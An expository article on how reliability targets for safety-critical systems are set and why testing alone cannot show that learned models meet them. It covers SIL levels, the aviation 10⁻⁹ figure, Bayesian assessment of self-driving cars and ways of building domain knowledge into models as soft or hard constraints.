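# Domain knowledge in learned models for safety-critical systems: reliability requirements and the cost of failure

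## Reliability targets, limits on loss and domain knowledge

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or badly damage property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, railway signalling, radiation therapy machines, anti-lock brakes and the emergency shutdown systems of nuclear and chemical plants. For most of the history of such systems, engineers wrote the behaviour by hand, from requirements that another engineer could check. They now also want to use learned models, which are functions fitted to data. A learned model can perform tasks that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image.

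Some safety-critical systems must fail only very rarely, or cause great losses when they fail, and it is hard to show from data alone that a learned model is good enough for them. One response is to add what engineers and scientists know about the application to the model, such as physical laws, the limits of the equipment or the rules of the road. How much this knowledge must contribute depends on how rare the failures must be.

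### Harm, risk and tolerable risk

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of US scientists and engineers, adapts its definitions from an international standards guide. Harm is physical injury, or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. Risk combines the frequency and severity of harm, so a very rare reactor meltdown and a fairly common car crash can be compared on one scale. Because every system carries some risk, the committee defines a system as safe when its risk is below the tolerable level, which is the combination of frequency and severity of harm that society accepts in a given setting.

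Companies, regulators, engineers and the public have to settle that threshold by argument, since engineers cannot calculate it, and it varies with the setting. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between airline and military service, and the Wright brothers accepted far more danger than passengers do now. The threshold also depends on what the machine replaces. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons fail fairly often, so a robot of only moderate dependability could still lower the risk to patients. In commercial aviation, by contrast, the existing risk is very low. The National Academies cite a fatality risk for jets of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, at which a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

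### From an accident to a number

Engineers base a component's reliability target on the accident it must help prevent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, they start from the larger system. They work out which computer failures could lead to an accident, how likely each is to do so, and how often the surrounding plant enters a state where such a failure matters. They then set the computer's target to keep the total risk of an accident below the tolerable level.

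If the pressure in an industrial vessel reaches a dangerous level once in ten years, and the regulator tolerates one fatal burst in 50,000 years, a protective function that relieves the pressure may fail on at most one demand in 5,000. This fraction is the probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective function fails when it is needed.

Some functions, such as flight control, operate continuously rather than on demand, so their reliability targets are failure rates per hour. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives targets of 10⁻³ failures per demand for the software-based primary protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B and 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft flight control. Availability is a better measure than either for a telephone switch, because its users lose more the longer it is down.

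The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508, on which many industries build their own rules, sorts targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, in continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
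| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

To choose a level, engineers estimate the risk without the protective function and divide it by the tolerable risk. The result is the factor by which the function must reduce the risk, and each further factor of ten raises the level by one. The vessel above needs a reduction by a factor of 5,000, so its protective function must meet SIL 3. If SIL 4 would not be enough, the plant also needs another safeguard, such as a mechanical relief valve. The National Academies suggest SIL 1 for the traffic lights at an intersection and SIL 4 for fly-by-wire flight controls.

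The bands count only dangerous failures, so they exclude cases where a shutdown system stops a healthy plant, even though this is also a failure and may cost the owner a lot of money.

A SIL is also a label for a set of recommended development practices. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still did not agree on what reliability can be claimed for a system because it was developed using the practices for a given level. The same article gives the requirement for Sizewell B's protection system as 10⁻⁷ failures per demand, whereas Littlewood had reported 10⁻³. The stricter figure probably covers the whole system and the looser one only its software-based part. If two systems fail independently, one on 1 in 1,000 demands and the other on 1 in 10,000, both would fail together on 1 in 10 million. If that reading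 is right, the designers met a strict target for the plant with a much less strict requirement for the software.

### The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour

The best-known target of all is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on airplane systems, traces the number to British work on Concorde in the 1960s. The derivation is short:

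1. British regulators took the probability of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. They estimated roughly that 10 percent of such accidents came from the aircraft's systems, which left those systems a budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. Checking that every hazard on the aircraft added up to less than this proved impractical, so they assumed at most 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic and divided the budget equally, giving each 10⁻⁹ per hour.

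The FAA still uses the figure as the strictest limit on a scale that requires more severe failures to be rarer. A "major" failure condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" condition, which may kill a small number of people, and 10⁻⁹ for a "catastrophic" one, which causes multiple deaths and usually the loss of the airplane.

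Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours gives a probability of about 0.1 that at least one such failure will occur among 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. (The figure is correct if each aircraft flies about 3,300 hours a year, which makes about 100 million hours for the fleet.) They think a probability of 0.1 is not an unreasonable requirement for one critical system among many. The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so if an aircraft type had 100 of them, all exactly at the limit, the same fleet would be expected to suffer about ten catastrophic failures in its lifetime.

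According to the FAA, the 10⁻⁹ figure is neither a goal nor an expectation for the accident rate, and meeting it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. A separate rule forbids any single failure from being catastrophic. Most important for learned models, the aviation requirement as Littlewood and Strigini quote it excludes software faults. Regulators have dealt with those mainly by requiring a rigorous development process, because exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible. Littlewood and Strigini object that it is unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when engineers treat every other risk numerically. Their objection applies at least as strongly to learned models, whose errors come from design rather than wear. But showing directly that a model meets a 10⁻⁹ target would take far more testing than anyone can carry out.

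### Limits on financial loss

This arithmetic also applies to harms other than death. Littlewood and Strigini include monetary loss among the consequences of computer failure and list banking alongside aircraft and railways. An operator can set a loss limit, the largest expected financial loss from failures that it accepts over a period, and derive a reliability target from it in the same way.

Take an invented chemical plant where an explosion would cost 50 million euros. A protective function shuts the process down when the reaction starts to run away, which happens once in five years on average. The operator accepts an expected loss of 5,000 euros a year. With *p* for the probability of failure on demand, the expected loss is

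0.2 demands a year × *p* × 50,000,000 euros = *p* × 10,000,000 euros a year.

To keep this at or below 5,000 euros, *p* can be at most 0.0005, or 5 failures in 10,000 demands, which is a SIL 3 target.

Suppose the protective function is a classifier, a learned model that sorts sensor readings into "normal" and "dangerous", and it misses 1 percent of demands. The expected loss is then 100,000 euros a year, twenty times the limit, even though a 99 percent detection rate would count as a success in many other uses.

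An expected loss is an average, and an operator's actual losses can be very different. At the limit, a plant explodes on average once in 10,000 years, and with the classifier once in 500, so the owner of a single plant would probably see no explosion in either case. A company with 100 such plants would have one about every five years instead of one in a century. A firm that would be bankrupted by a single loss of 50 million euros also has reason to set its limit lower than the average suggests. If the explosion could kill people, the operator must meet the stricter of two targets, one based on the loss limit it chooses and the other on the tolerable risk to other people, which is not up to the operator.

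### Learned models and rare inputs

Engineers train a model by running an algorithm that adjusts its numerical parameters to reduce a measure of its errors on the training examples. A large neural network has millions or billions of these parameters. The trained model is an approximation, and it may err on new inputs even if it makes no errors on its training data. The National Academies point out that the statistical guarantees that bound such errors rest on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

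Good average accuracy is weak evidence about rare inputs, because they barely affect the average. Suppose the sensors in the chemical plant deliver one reading a second, and the plant has one runaway reaction in five years, visible in the readings for one minute before it is too late to act. A model that always answers "normal" is wrong on only 60 of about 158 million readings. Its accuracy is above 99.9999 percent, yet it misses the runaway reaction. That flaw would be easy to notice, but a subtler model can also have excellent results overall and poor ones in fog, or on a valve fault that appears only twice in the training data. Training tends to reproduce the problem. If the error measure weights all examples equally, a kind of input that makes up a millionth of the data has about a millionth of the influence on the result.

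Inputs that the training data do not cover at all are worse, and the National Academies' committee holds that nobody can trust a learned model on them. These inputs are also hard to identify. A camera image consists of so many numbers that every image is far from every other, and existing methods have difficulty deciding whether a new one resembles anything in the training set. Small changes to an image can matter as much as large ones. The image classifier AlexNet labeled a school bus as an ostrich after a change to the pixels that was too slight for a person to see.

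The committee counts an error rate of 5 percent as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, whereas critical subsystems are required to have failure rates below 10⁻⁹. It judges this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 5 percent is a rate per image and targets such as 10⁻⁹ are usually rates per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, and a model with a 5 percent error rate would mislabel 1,800 of them. Most of these errors would hurt nobody, and a car approaching a pedestrian has many images in which to detect him, although a model that misses him in one image is likely to miss him in the next. Still, 1,800 errors an hour is about twelve orders of magnitude more than one failure in a billion hours, which is a lot for these factors to make up. Many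 current safety standards do not directly consider learned models.

### From domain knowledge to a constraint

Domain knowledge is what people know about an application independently of the training data. It is attractive for safety-critical systems because it does not become scarcer where the data are sparse. For example, a vessel bursts at the same pressure whether or not anyone has recorded a reading near that pressure.

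Domain knowledge becomes a constraint once someone states it precisely enough to check a model's output against it. For a water tank, the physical law of conservation of mass means that inflow minus outflow equals the rate at which the contents grow. A predicted water level that breaks this equation by more than the error of the flow meters violates the constraint, however well it agrees with past data. The engineering limit "do not overload the vessel" is too vague to check, but it becomes a constraint when written as "if the gauge reads above 9 bar, the output must be 'shut down'". The traffic rule that cars stop at a red light becomes a constraint on the car's planned path, which must not cross the stop line while the signal is red and the car has not yet reached the line.

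Each translation adds details that the original lacked, such as a tolerance, a threshold or the conditions under which the rule applies, and any of these can be wrong. A leaking tank will violate the equation without breaking any physical law, and a police officer may wave cars through a red light. The traffic rule is also weak because it relies on the car's camera, and usually on another learned model, to identify the colour of the signal. If that model mistakes red for green, the planned path crosses the line and the check finds no violation. The 9-bar rule also depends on its gauge, but a gauge is a simple device, and engineers can measure how often it fails.

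There are four competing views on where the assurance for a learned model should come from. The first is that engineers should build the constraints into the model, through its training or structure, so that it rarely or never violates them. The second is that they should apply formal verification to a trained model. Verification either proves mathematically that the model satisfies a constraint for every input in a stated range or finds an input that violates it. The third is that engineers should restrict the model's role and leave the guarantee to a separate, simpler safety monitor that can override it. The fourth is that they should collect more data and operating experience, and widen the model's use as its record grows.

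## What testing alone can show about rare failures

The most direct evidence that a system rarely fails is a long period of operation without a failure. The length required depends on the target failure rate. A few days on a test bench can be enough for some protective functions, but a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires about 340,000 years.

### The length of a failure-free test

Suppose that a system fails with probability *p* in each hour, independently of every other hour. It survives one hour with probability 1 − *p* and *n* hours with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small *p* is very close to e^(−*pn*). A tester who wants confidence *c* that the failure rate is below *p* makes the test so long that a system with exactly that rate would survive it with a probability of only 1 − *c*. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 1 − *c* gives

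*n* = −ln(1 − *c*) / *p*.

For 95 percent confidence, the test must run without a failure for about three times the average time between failures at the target rate. For 99 percent, it must run for about 4.6 times that average. The same multiples apply when the test is measured in demands or miles instead of time. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) applies them to the levels of IEC 61508.

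| Target | Failure-free test, 95% confidence | Failure-free test, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ per demand (the chemical plant's shutdown function) | 6,000 demands | 9,200 demands |
| 10⁻⁴ per demand (upper limit of SIL 4) | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁸ per hour (upper limit of SIL 4 in continuous operation) | 300 million hours, or 34,000 years | 460 million hours, or 52,000 years |
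| 10⁻⁹ per hour (catastrophic failures in aviation) | 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years | 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years |

The chemical plant has one runaway reaction in five years, so 6,000 real demands would take 30,000 years. But if a simulated runaway lasts a minute, a test bench could run 6,000 in 100 hours. Testing can therefore support a target of this size, provided that the simulated runaways resemble real ones and the bench detects every miss. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that the doubt was now about the equipment that runs the tests and the "oracle", the mechanism that judges whether each output is right. They also rejected the fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that other writers had attributed to them. The reliability that testers can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence they can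 collect.

Ninety-five percent confidence in this sense means that a system just missing its target would fail during 19 out of 20 such tests. It does not mean that the system has a 95 percent probability of meeting the target. That probability also depends on how likely the system was to meet the target before the test, which the formula leaves out.

### More copies and fewer bugs

Testing many copies at once saves calendar time, though not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) used a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is ten times stricter than the aviation figure. A single copy that just meets this target runs for an average of 1.14 million years before it fails. Among 10,000 copies, the first failure comes after an average of 114 years, and one failure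 is very little evidence for an estimate. By the formula above, a failure-free test of 10,000 copies would take about 340 years to reach 95 percent confidence. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

Repairing bugs as testing finds them would take far too long to reach the target, at least for the six programs from an earlier experiment that Butler and Finelli analyzed. They used a reliability growth model, which fits a trend to the failure rate as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolates it. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth, and on the fitted trend each repair divides it by about four. A system that processes ten inputs a second needs a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input to meet the target. On the trend, the programmers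 would have to remove 23 bugs, and the program would by then fail so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The trend is optimistic, because the last three repairs in the data each reduced the failure rate by a factor of less than two. Across the six programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Systems that receive inputs slowly but run quickly on a test bench are easier to test for rare failures. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time to a failure at the target rate is only 1.3 years. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, and the program usually needs most of the computer's capacity to keep up.

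Littlewood and Strigini explain that repair brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause the most failures appear first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it removes less risk. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which could make the system worse by any amount, and they see no way to rule this out except another long run without failures. This risk is probably greater for learned models, since engineers often repair them by retraining, which can change the output for any input.

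### Prior belief and failure-free operation

Bayesian statistics treats the failure rate as an unknown quantity and describes an observer's uncertainty about it with a probability distribution. The distribution before the test is called the prior, and Bayes' theorem combines it with the test results into a posterior. Littlewood and Strigini work out the case of an observer with no prior belief about the rate, who has seen *t*₀ hours without a failure. For this observer the probability that the system survives another *t* hours is

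*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, a system has a 99 percent chance of surviving the next 10 hours, an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving the next million. In general, a system that has run for *t* hours without failure has an even chance of failing within the next *t* hours. An even chance of surviving another billion hours therefore requires a billion hours of observation without failure.

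A strong prior belief can make up for limited testing, but nearly all the confidence then comes from that belief rather than from the test. In one example, an observer needs a system to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but will test it for only a thousand. The observer must already believe the system has that chance before the test begins.

A belief that software will rarely fail needs scientific grounds, and software offers fewer of them than older branches of engineering. A bridge designed for twice its expected load will probably carry the expected load, because steel responds continuously to stress. Software has no comparable measure of stress. Developers can point to their record, but if a method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is only (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).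 After ten successes in ten uses, that probability is about 92 percent. Even this figure assumes that somebody knows the ten earlier products met their very strict targets, and that the new product is similar to them. Mathematical proof can also support the belief, but it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong.

### A conservative calculation for self-driving cars

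The Bayesian approach requires a prior distribution over every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify a complete one, so they tend to pick a prior convenient for calculation. When the test contains few failures or none, the shape of that prior can determine the result. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with them.

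In the United States in 2013, human drivers had a rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatal events per mile, or about one in 92 million miles. In a widely cited study for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars must travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The failure-free formula gives 275 million miles without a fatality at 95 percent confidence.

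Suppose that the engineers set a goal *ε* of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a hundred times safer than human drivers. Before any road testing, an assessor has a justified belief, with probability *θ*, that the cars meet this goal. This *θ* is called the prior confidence. The assessor wants to claim only that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, meaning that their rate is no higher than *p* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile.

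Zhao and colleagues prove that the least favourable distribution has just two points. It places the probability *θ* exactly at *ε*, because this is the worst rate at which the goal still holds. The remaining 1 − *θ* goes just above *p*. There the claim is false, but only barely, so the cars have the best chance of completing the test without a fatality and passing for good ones. After *n* miles without a fatality, the assessor's confidence in the claim is the share of the surviving probability that belongs to the good cars:

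*c* = *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Solving for *n* gives, very nearly,

*n* = ln[*c*(1 − *θ*) / ((1 − *c*)*θ*)] / (*p* − *ε*).

With *c* = 0.95 and *θ* = 0.9, the logarithm is ln(19/9), or 0.747, and dividing it by 1.079 × 10⁻⁸ gives 69 million miles. With *θ* = 0.1, the logarithm is ln(171), or 5.14, which gives 476 million miles. A confident assessor therefore needs a quarter of the RAND mileage, and a doubtful one needs nearly twice the RAND mileage. The two methods agree when the prior confidence is about one half.

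The 69 million miles are a weak test because cars slightly worse than human drivers would complete them without a fatality 47 percent of the time. The miles only raise the assessor's confidence from 90 to 95 percent, so most of the assurance predates driving on public roads. An assessor who started at 95 percent would not need the miles.

In the example, the prior confidence of 0.9 rests on safety channels that back up the car's learned models and involve no machine learning. These channels have a simple job, such as stopping the car, and engineers can verify them by conventional methods. The example does not show that adding constraints to a learned model would justify the same confidence. Zhao and colleagues would also count formal verification of a neural network towards the figure, where such evidence exists. They suggest estimating the confidence from the fraction of similar systems,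 verified to a similar standard, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. They write that further investigation is needed into how to support prior beliefs strong enough for self-driving cars.

The goal also limits what the assessor can claim. The stated belief does not require any probability for rates below *ε*, so the least favourable distribution puts none there, and Bayes' theorem cannot raise a probability of zero. However many miles the cars drive without a fatality, the assessor cannot conclude by this method that they are 200 times safer than human drivers.

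Modest reliability targets require few test miles. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles for restricted industrial or agricultural sites, with a goal of 10⁻⁴ failures per mile and a claim of 10⁻³. The test takes fewer than 1,000 miles with a prior confidence of 0.9, compared with about 3,000 under the failure-free formula.

### Fatalities and new versions

If a single fatality occurs, each term in the formula for *c* gains a factor equal to its own fatality rate, since a car with a higher rate is more likely to have caused the death. The least favourable assumption then puts the good cars at the lowest possible rate instead of at *ε*, because a fatality is the strongest evidence against cars that almost never cause one. Zhao and colleagues set this lowest rate at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, to allow for catastrophic hardware failures such as a burst tyre on a motorway. At that rate, the fatality shifts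 the odds towards the cars being bad by a factor of about ten million. Further miles can still outweigh this, but the formula requires about 1.56 billion in total, over twenty times the original 69 million.

For a stricter claim of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, Zhao and colleagues calculate that 3.88 billion miles are needed after one fatality. A conventional Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely gives 1.15 billion. Much of the difference comes from the floor, so an assessor who could justify more detailed beliefs about the good cars would need fewer miles.

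Developers also keep changing the cars. Suppose that version A has driven its 69 million miles without a fatality and the company replaces it with version B, which has a retrained model. If the assessor were certain that B is no worse than A, B could rely entirely on A's miles. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, B needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own to support the same claim of human-level safety. At 80 percent confidence, B needs about 170 million, which is more than A needed.

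The last figure arises because the assessor started with a prior confidence of 0.9 that version A was safe, but believes only that B is probably no worse than A. The least favourable distribution now includes the possibility that A was almost perfect and the update made the car slightly worse than a human driver. A's clean record is not evidence against this possibility, and a very long record makes it more plausible relative to the others. Beyond a certain point, more miles by A therefore increase the number that B must drive. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to a new city.

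Disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the car, are far more common than fatalities, so a falling rate can be detected sooner. Zhao and colleagues accept such trends for planning tests but reject them as evidence of safety. A better model may make the driver less attentive, which reduces disengagements without making the car safer. A trend also describes past versions, and the newest update may not follow it.

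### Tests that are not independent

The figures so far assume that the outcomes of individual miles or tests are independent, that future inputs have the same distribution as the tested ones, and that testers notice every failure. Ladkin describes software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. No number of operating hours without jamming would have revealed this dependence.

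Learned models give particular reason to doubt that test results are independent. A model that cannot recognise pedestrians in fog may fail repeatedly while the fog lasts, and a long test in clear weather will record none of these failures. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) developed a way to include such doubts in the conservative calculation and concluded that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic.

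Besides the failure probability, their model has a second unknown, the probability that a failure is followed by another. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If the second is larger, failures and successes both come in clusters. In the extreme case, a system that passes its first test passes all the others, so 100,000 successes are no better evidence than one.

A small suspicion that test outcomes are clustered can be enough to undermine a reliability claim. Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider a system that has passed 100,000 tests, with an engineering goal of one failure in 100,000. Assuming the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99 percent confident that the failure probability is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor assigns even a 0.35 percent probability to clustered outcomes, the bound rises to 0.1,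 about 2,000 times higher. A system that exactly meets the goal has only a 37 percent chance of passing 100,000 tests, while a perfectly clustered one passes them nearly every time. Passing the tests therefore raises the probability of clustering to around 1 percent, which is the most doubt that 99 percent confidence allows.

With still more successes, the assessor's confidence falls. If the system might be free of faults, as a very simple shutdown system might be, confidence does not fall, because a perfect system also passes every test, but it still levels off below certainty. A few failures can help in the long run because they show that the outcomes are not perfectly clustered, but the assessor then needs many more successes to make up for them.

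Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, repeat the warning that small departures from independence can have a large effect. Their calculations assume independence and show how much the choice of prior still matters. An assessor who wants a 99 percent probability that a system will handle its next 46 demands needs to see 4,602 successful demands if the prior treats all failure probabilities as equally likely. If the assessor keeps only a coarse outline of that prior and uses the worst distribution that fits it, the number is about ten times higher, at 46,861 in one case.

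More tests of the same kind do not remove doubt about whether test results cluster. A long series of successes may mean that the system is reliable, or that the test inputs were all easy or the oracle missed the failures. Salako and Zhao advise assessors to find evidence against these other explanations before testing, because otherwise testing may never give them the confidence they need.

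## The case for building domain knowledge into the model

The way engineers build a model can provide some of the evidence that an assessor needs before testing. If the model's structure makes a mistake impossible, nobody has to run the model for millions of hours to measure how often that mistake occurs.

### Missing data and known requirements

Training examples are scarcest where failures do the most harm, and nobody can cause accidents to collect more. Domain knowledge does not depend on such examples. In the survey *Informed Machine Learning*, von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019) write that purely data-driven methods most obviously reach their limits when data is scarce. They add that a model trained only on data may break natural laws, regulations or security guidelines.

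*Machine Learning with Requirements*, a manifesto by Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), argues that when a model behaves in an unintended way, it violates some requirement, which people may have known before they collected any data. Models unsurprisingly break requirements that nobody took into account, the manifesto argues, and software engineers have long known that repairs cost more the later they consider a requirement. It therefore proposes that developers write the requirements first, use them to shape the dataset, the model and the tests, and revise them as problems come up. Accuracy becomes one requirement among several. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, some researchers compared scans of Covid-19 patients with a commonly used set of children's chest scans, so their classifiers learned to tell adults from children. A written requirement on the ages in the dataset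 could have prevented this.

The manifesto also reports an experiment that tested whether models meet a requirement that is true by definition. A person's risk of developing diabetes within ten years cannot be lower than the risk within nine, because the ten years include the nine. The researchers used records from UK Biobank, a health study of about 500,000 people in Britain, and trained a separate model for each period from one to ten years. With logistic regression and random forests, two long-established methods, the predicted risk fell at least once as the period lengthened for around 20 percent of patients. With neural networks and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, this happened for more than 99 percent.

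This test is strict because each patient's forecast has nine chances to fail and even the smallest dip counts as a violation. The researchers concede that these violations probably have little direct practical effect. But more accurate models did not make fewer of them, and the method with the fewest was the least accurate at five years.

### Sources, forms and places of entry

von Rueden and colleagues use the name informed machine learning for methods that learn from data and also from prior knowledge, where the knowledge has an independent source and a formal representation and enters the process explicitly. They classify these methods by three properties:

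- **Source.** The knowledge comes from science and engineering, from everyday life (birds have feathers) or from the experience of experts such as physicians.
- **Form.** It consists of algebraic equations, differential equations, simulation results, spatial invariances (properties that stay the same under shifts or rotations), logic rules, knowledge graphs (networks of facts such as "man wears shirt"), probabilistic relations or human feedback.
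- **Place of entry.** It enters through the training data, the model's structure, the training objective or a check on the final output.

Researchers usually put scientific equations into the training objective and simulation results into the training data, and they often put logic rules into the model's structure. The survey found that most researchers wanted better performance. Conformity with the knowledge was the main aim only for methods that act on the final output, so much of this research was not designed to provide a guarantee.

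How strong a guarantee domain knowledge can provide depends mainly on where it is added. A soft constraint is added in training, which penalises the model for breaking it but does not make breaking it impossible. A hard constraint is built into the model's structure, or enforced by a step applied to its output, so the model cannot break it.

### Simulated training data

A simulator is a program that solves the equations describing a process. For the chemical plant with the runaway reaction, engineers would write equations for the heat of the reaction and for the cooling system. They would run the simulator from many starting temperatures and with many cooling faults, record what the sensors would show, and label those readings "dangerous". Then they would train the classifier on both real and simulated readings.

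Ten thousand simulated runaways would add 600,000 dangerous readings to the 60 that the real plant produces in five years. Dangerous readings would then make up about one in 260 of all readings, up from less than one in a million. Von Rueden and colleagues describe the same approach for self-driving cars, whose developers simulate city traffic under specific weather and lighting conditions.

Training on simulated data makes a model less likely to miss a runaway reaction, but it doesn't guarantee the model's output for any input, even a simulated one, because the model learns from examples and not from the equations behind them. If the simulator leaves out a side reaction, that reaction will also be missing from the training data.

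### Penalties in the training objective

To impose a soft constraint, engineers add a term to the error measure that training reduces. The term grows as the model breaks the constraint:

total error = error on the labelled examples + *λ* × violation.

The weight *λ* determines how much a violation counts relative to an ordinary error. Engineers can calculate the violation from just an input and the model's output, so they can also apply the penalty to unlabelled inputs.

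Al Machot, Horsch and Ullah (2024), in *Symbolic-AI-Fusion Deep Learning (SAIF-DL)*, give the example of a battery whose charging voltage must not exceed 4.2 volts. The violation is zero up to 4.2 volts and equals the excess above that, so a prediction of 4.3 volts incurs a penalty of 0.1 × *λ*. Because the penalty shrinks steadily as the voltage comes down, the training algorithm can calculate which way to change the parameters, which it could not do from a count of violations.

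One experiment used an artificial task with 1,000 points to test a penalty for breaking a rule. Each point had two coordinates between 0 and 1, and its correct label was 1 if they added up to more than 1. The rule required the label 1 whenever the first coordinate exceeded 0.8. With the penalty, compliance with the rule rose from 0.78 to 0.95 and accuracy rose from 89.3 to 92.7 percent. Full compliance would have been a mistake, because the rule gives the wrong label for about a tenth of the points it covers. For example, it requires the label 1 for the point (0.85, 0.1), but the correct label there is 0.

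A logic rule such as "a traffic light is not both red and green" is either true or false, so it needs translation before it can serve as a penalty. Fuzzy logic replaces the two truth values with degrees between 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives "red" a score of 0.9 and "green" a score of 0.8. Then "not red" is true to degree 0.1 and "not green" to degree 0.2. The rule requires at least one of the two, so Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic adds their degrees and caps the sum at 1. The rule is therefore true to degree 0.3, and the penalty is the difference from 1, which is 0.7.

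The translation is imperfect. If the scores for red and green are both 0.51 and the system reports every label that scores above 0.5, it reports that the light is both red and green. Yet the rule counts as true to degree 0.98, so the penalty is close to zero.

Physics-informed neural networks apply penalties to differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rates of change. Take a metal rod with a heater at one end. Its temperature *u* at position *x* and time *t* obeys the heat equation

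∂*u*/∂*t* = *α* ∂²*u*/∂*x*²,

where *α* depends on the metal. Training then works as follows:

1. The network takes *x* and *t* as inputs and returns a temperature.
2. Automatic differentiation, a technique for calculating exactly how a network's output responds to small changes in its inputs, supplies the derivatives on both sides of the equation.
3. At many chosen positions and times, the computer calculates the residual, which is the difference between the two sides.
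4. The training algorithm reduces the squared residuals together with the errors at the thermometers and at the ends of the rod.

Computing the residual requires no measurement, so engineers can choose points where the rod has no thermometer. The penalty makes the residuals small at the chosen points, though rarely zero, and it does not act between them. von Rueden and colleagues therefore overstate the method's effect when they write that it ensures physically plausible outputs. Engineers would need formal verification to establish that a finished model obeys an equation or rule everywhere.

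### Four readings from a sealed vessel

In a sealed vessel, the pressure must not fall as the temperature rises. Suppose a noisy gauge reads 1.0, 1.4, 1.3 and 1.9 bar at four rising temperatures. A model that reproduces these readings exactly breaks the constraint between the second and third temperatures.

| | Lowest temperature | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge reading (bar) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
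| Fit with a hard constraint | 1.0 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.9 |
| Fit with a soft constraint, weight 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.375 | 1.325 | 1.9 |

The hard constraint allows only sequences that never fall, and the fit is the allowed sequence with the smallest sum of squared errors. Both values in the middle pair, 1.4 and 1.3, become their average, 1.35, because that is the single value with the smallest total squared error from the two. Statisticians call this method isotonic regression. In a longer series, it goes through the values in order, averages any value that is lower than the one before it with that earlier value, and then checks the average against the values before it.

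For the soft constraint, let *a* and *b* be the second and third values. As long as *a* is larger than *b*, the fit minimises

(*a* − 1.4)² + (*b* − 1.3)² + 0.05(*a* − *b*).

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2(*a* − 1.4) + 0.05 = 0 and 2(*b* − 1.3) − 0.05 = 0, so *a* is 1.375 and *b* is 1.325. The penalty halves the drop, from 0.1 to 0.05 bar. A violation remains because reducing the drop further would increase the squared error by more than it reduced the penalty.

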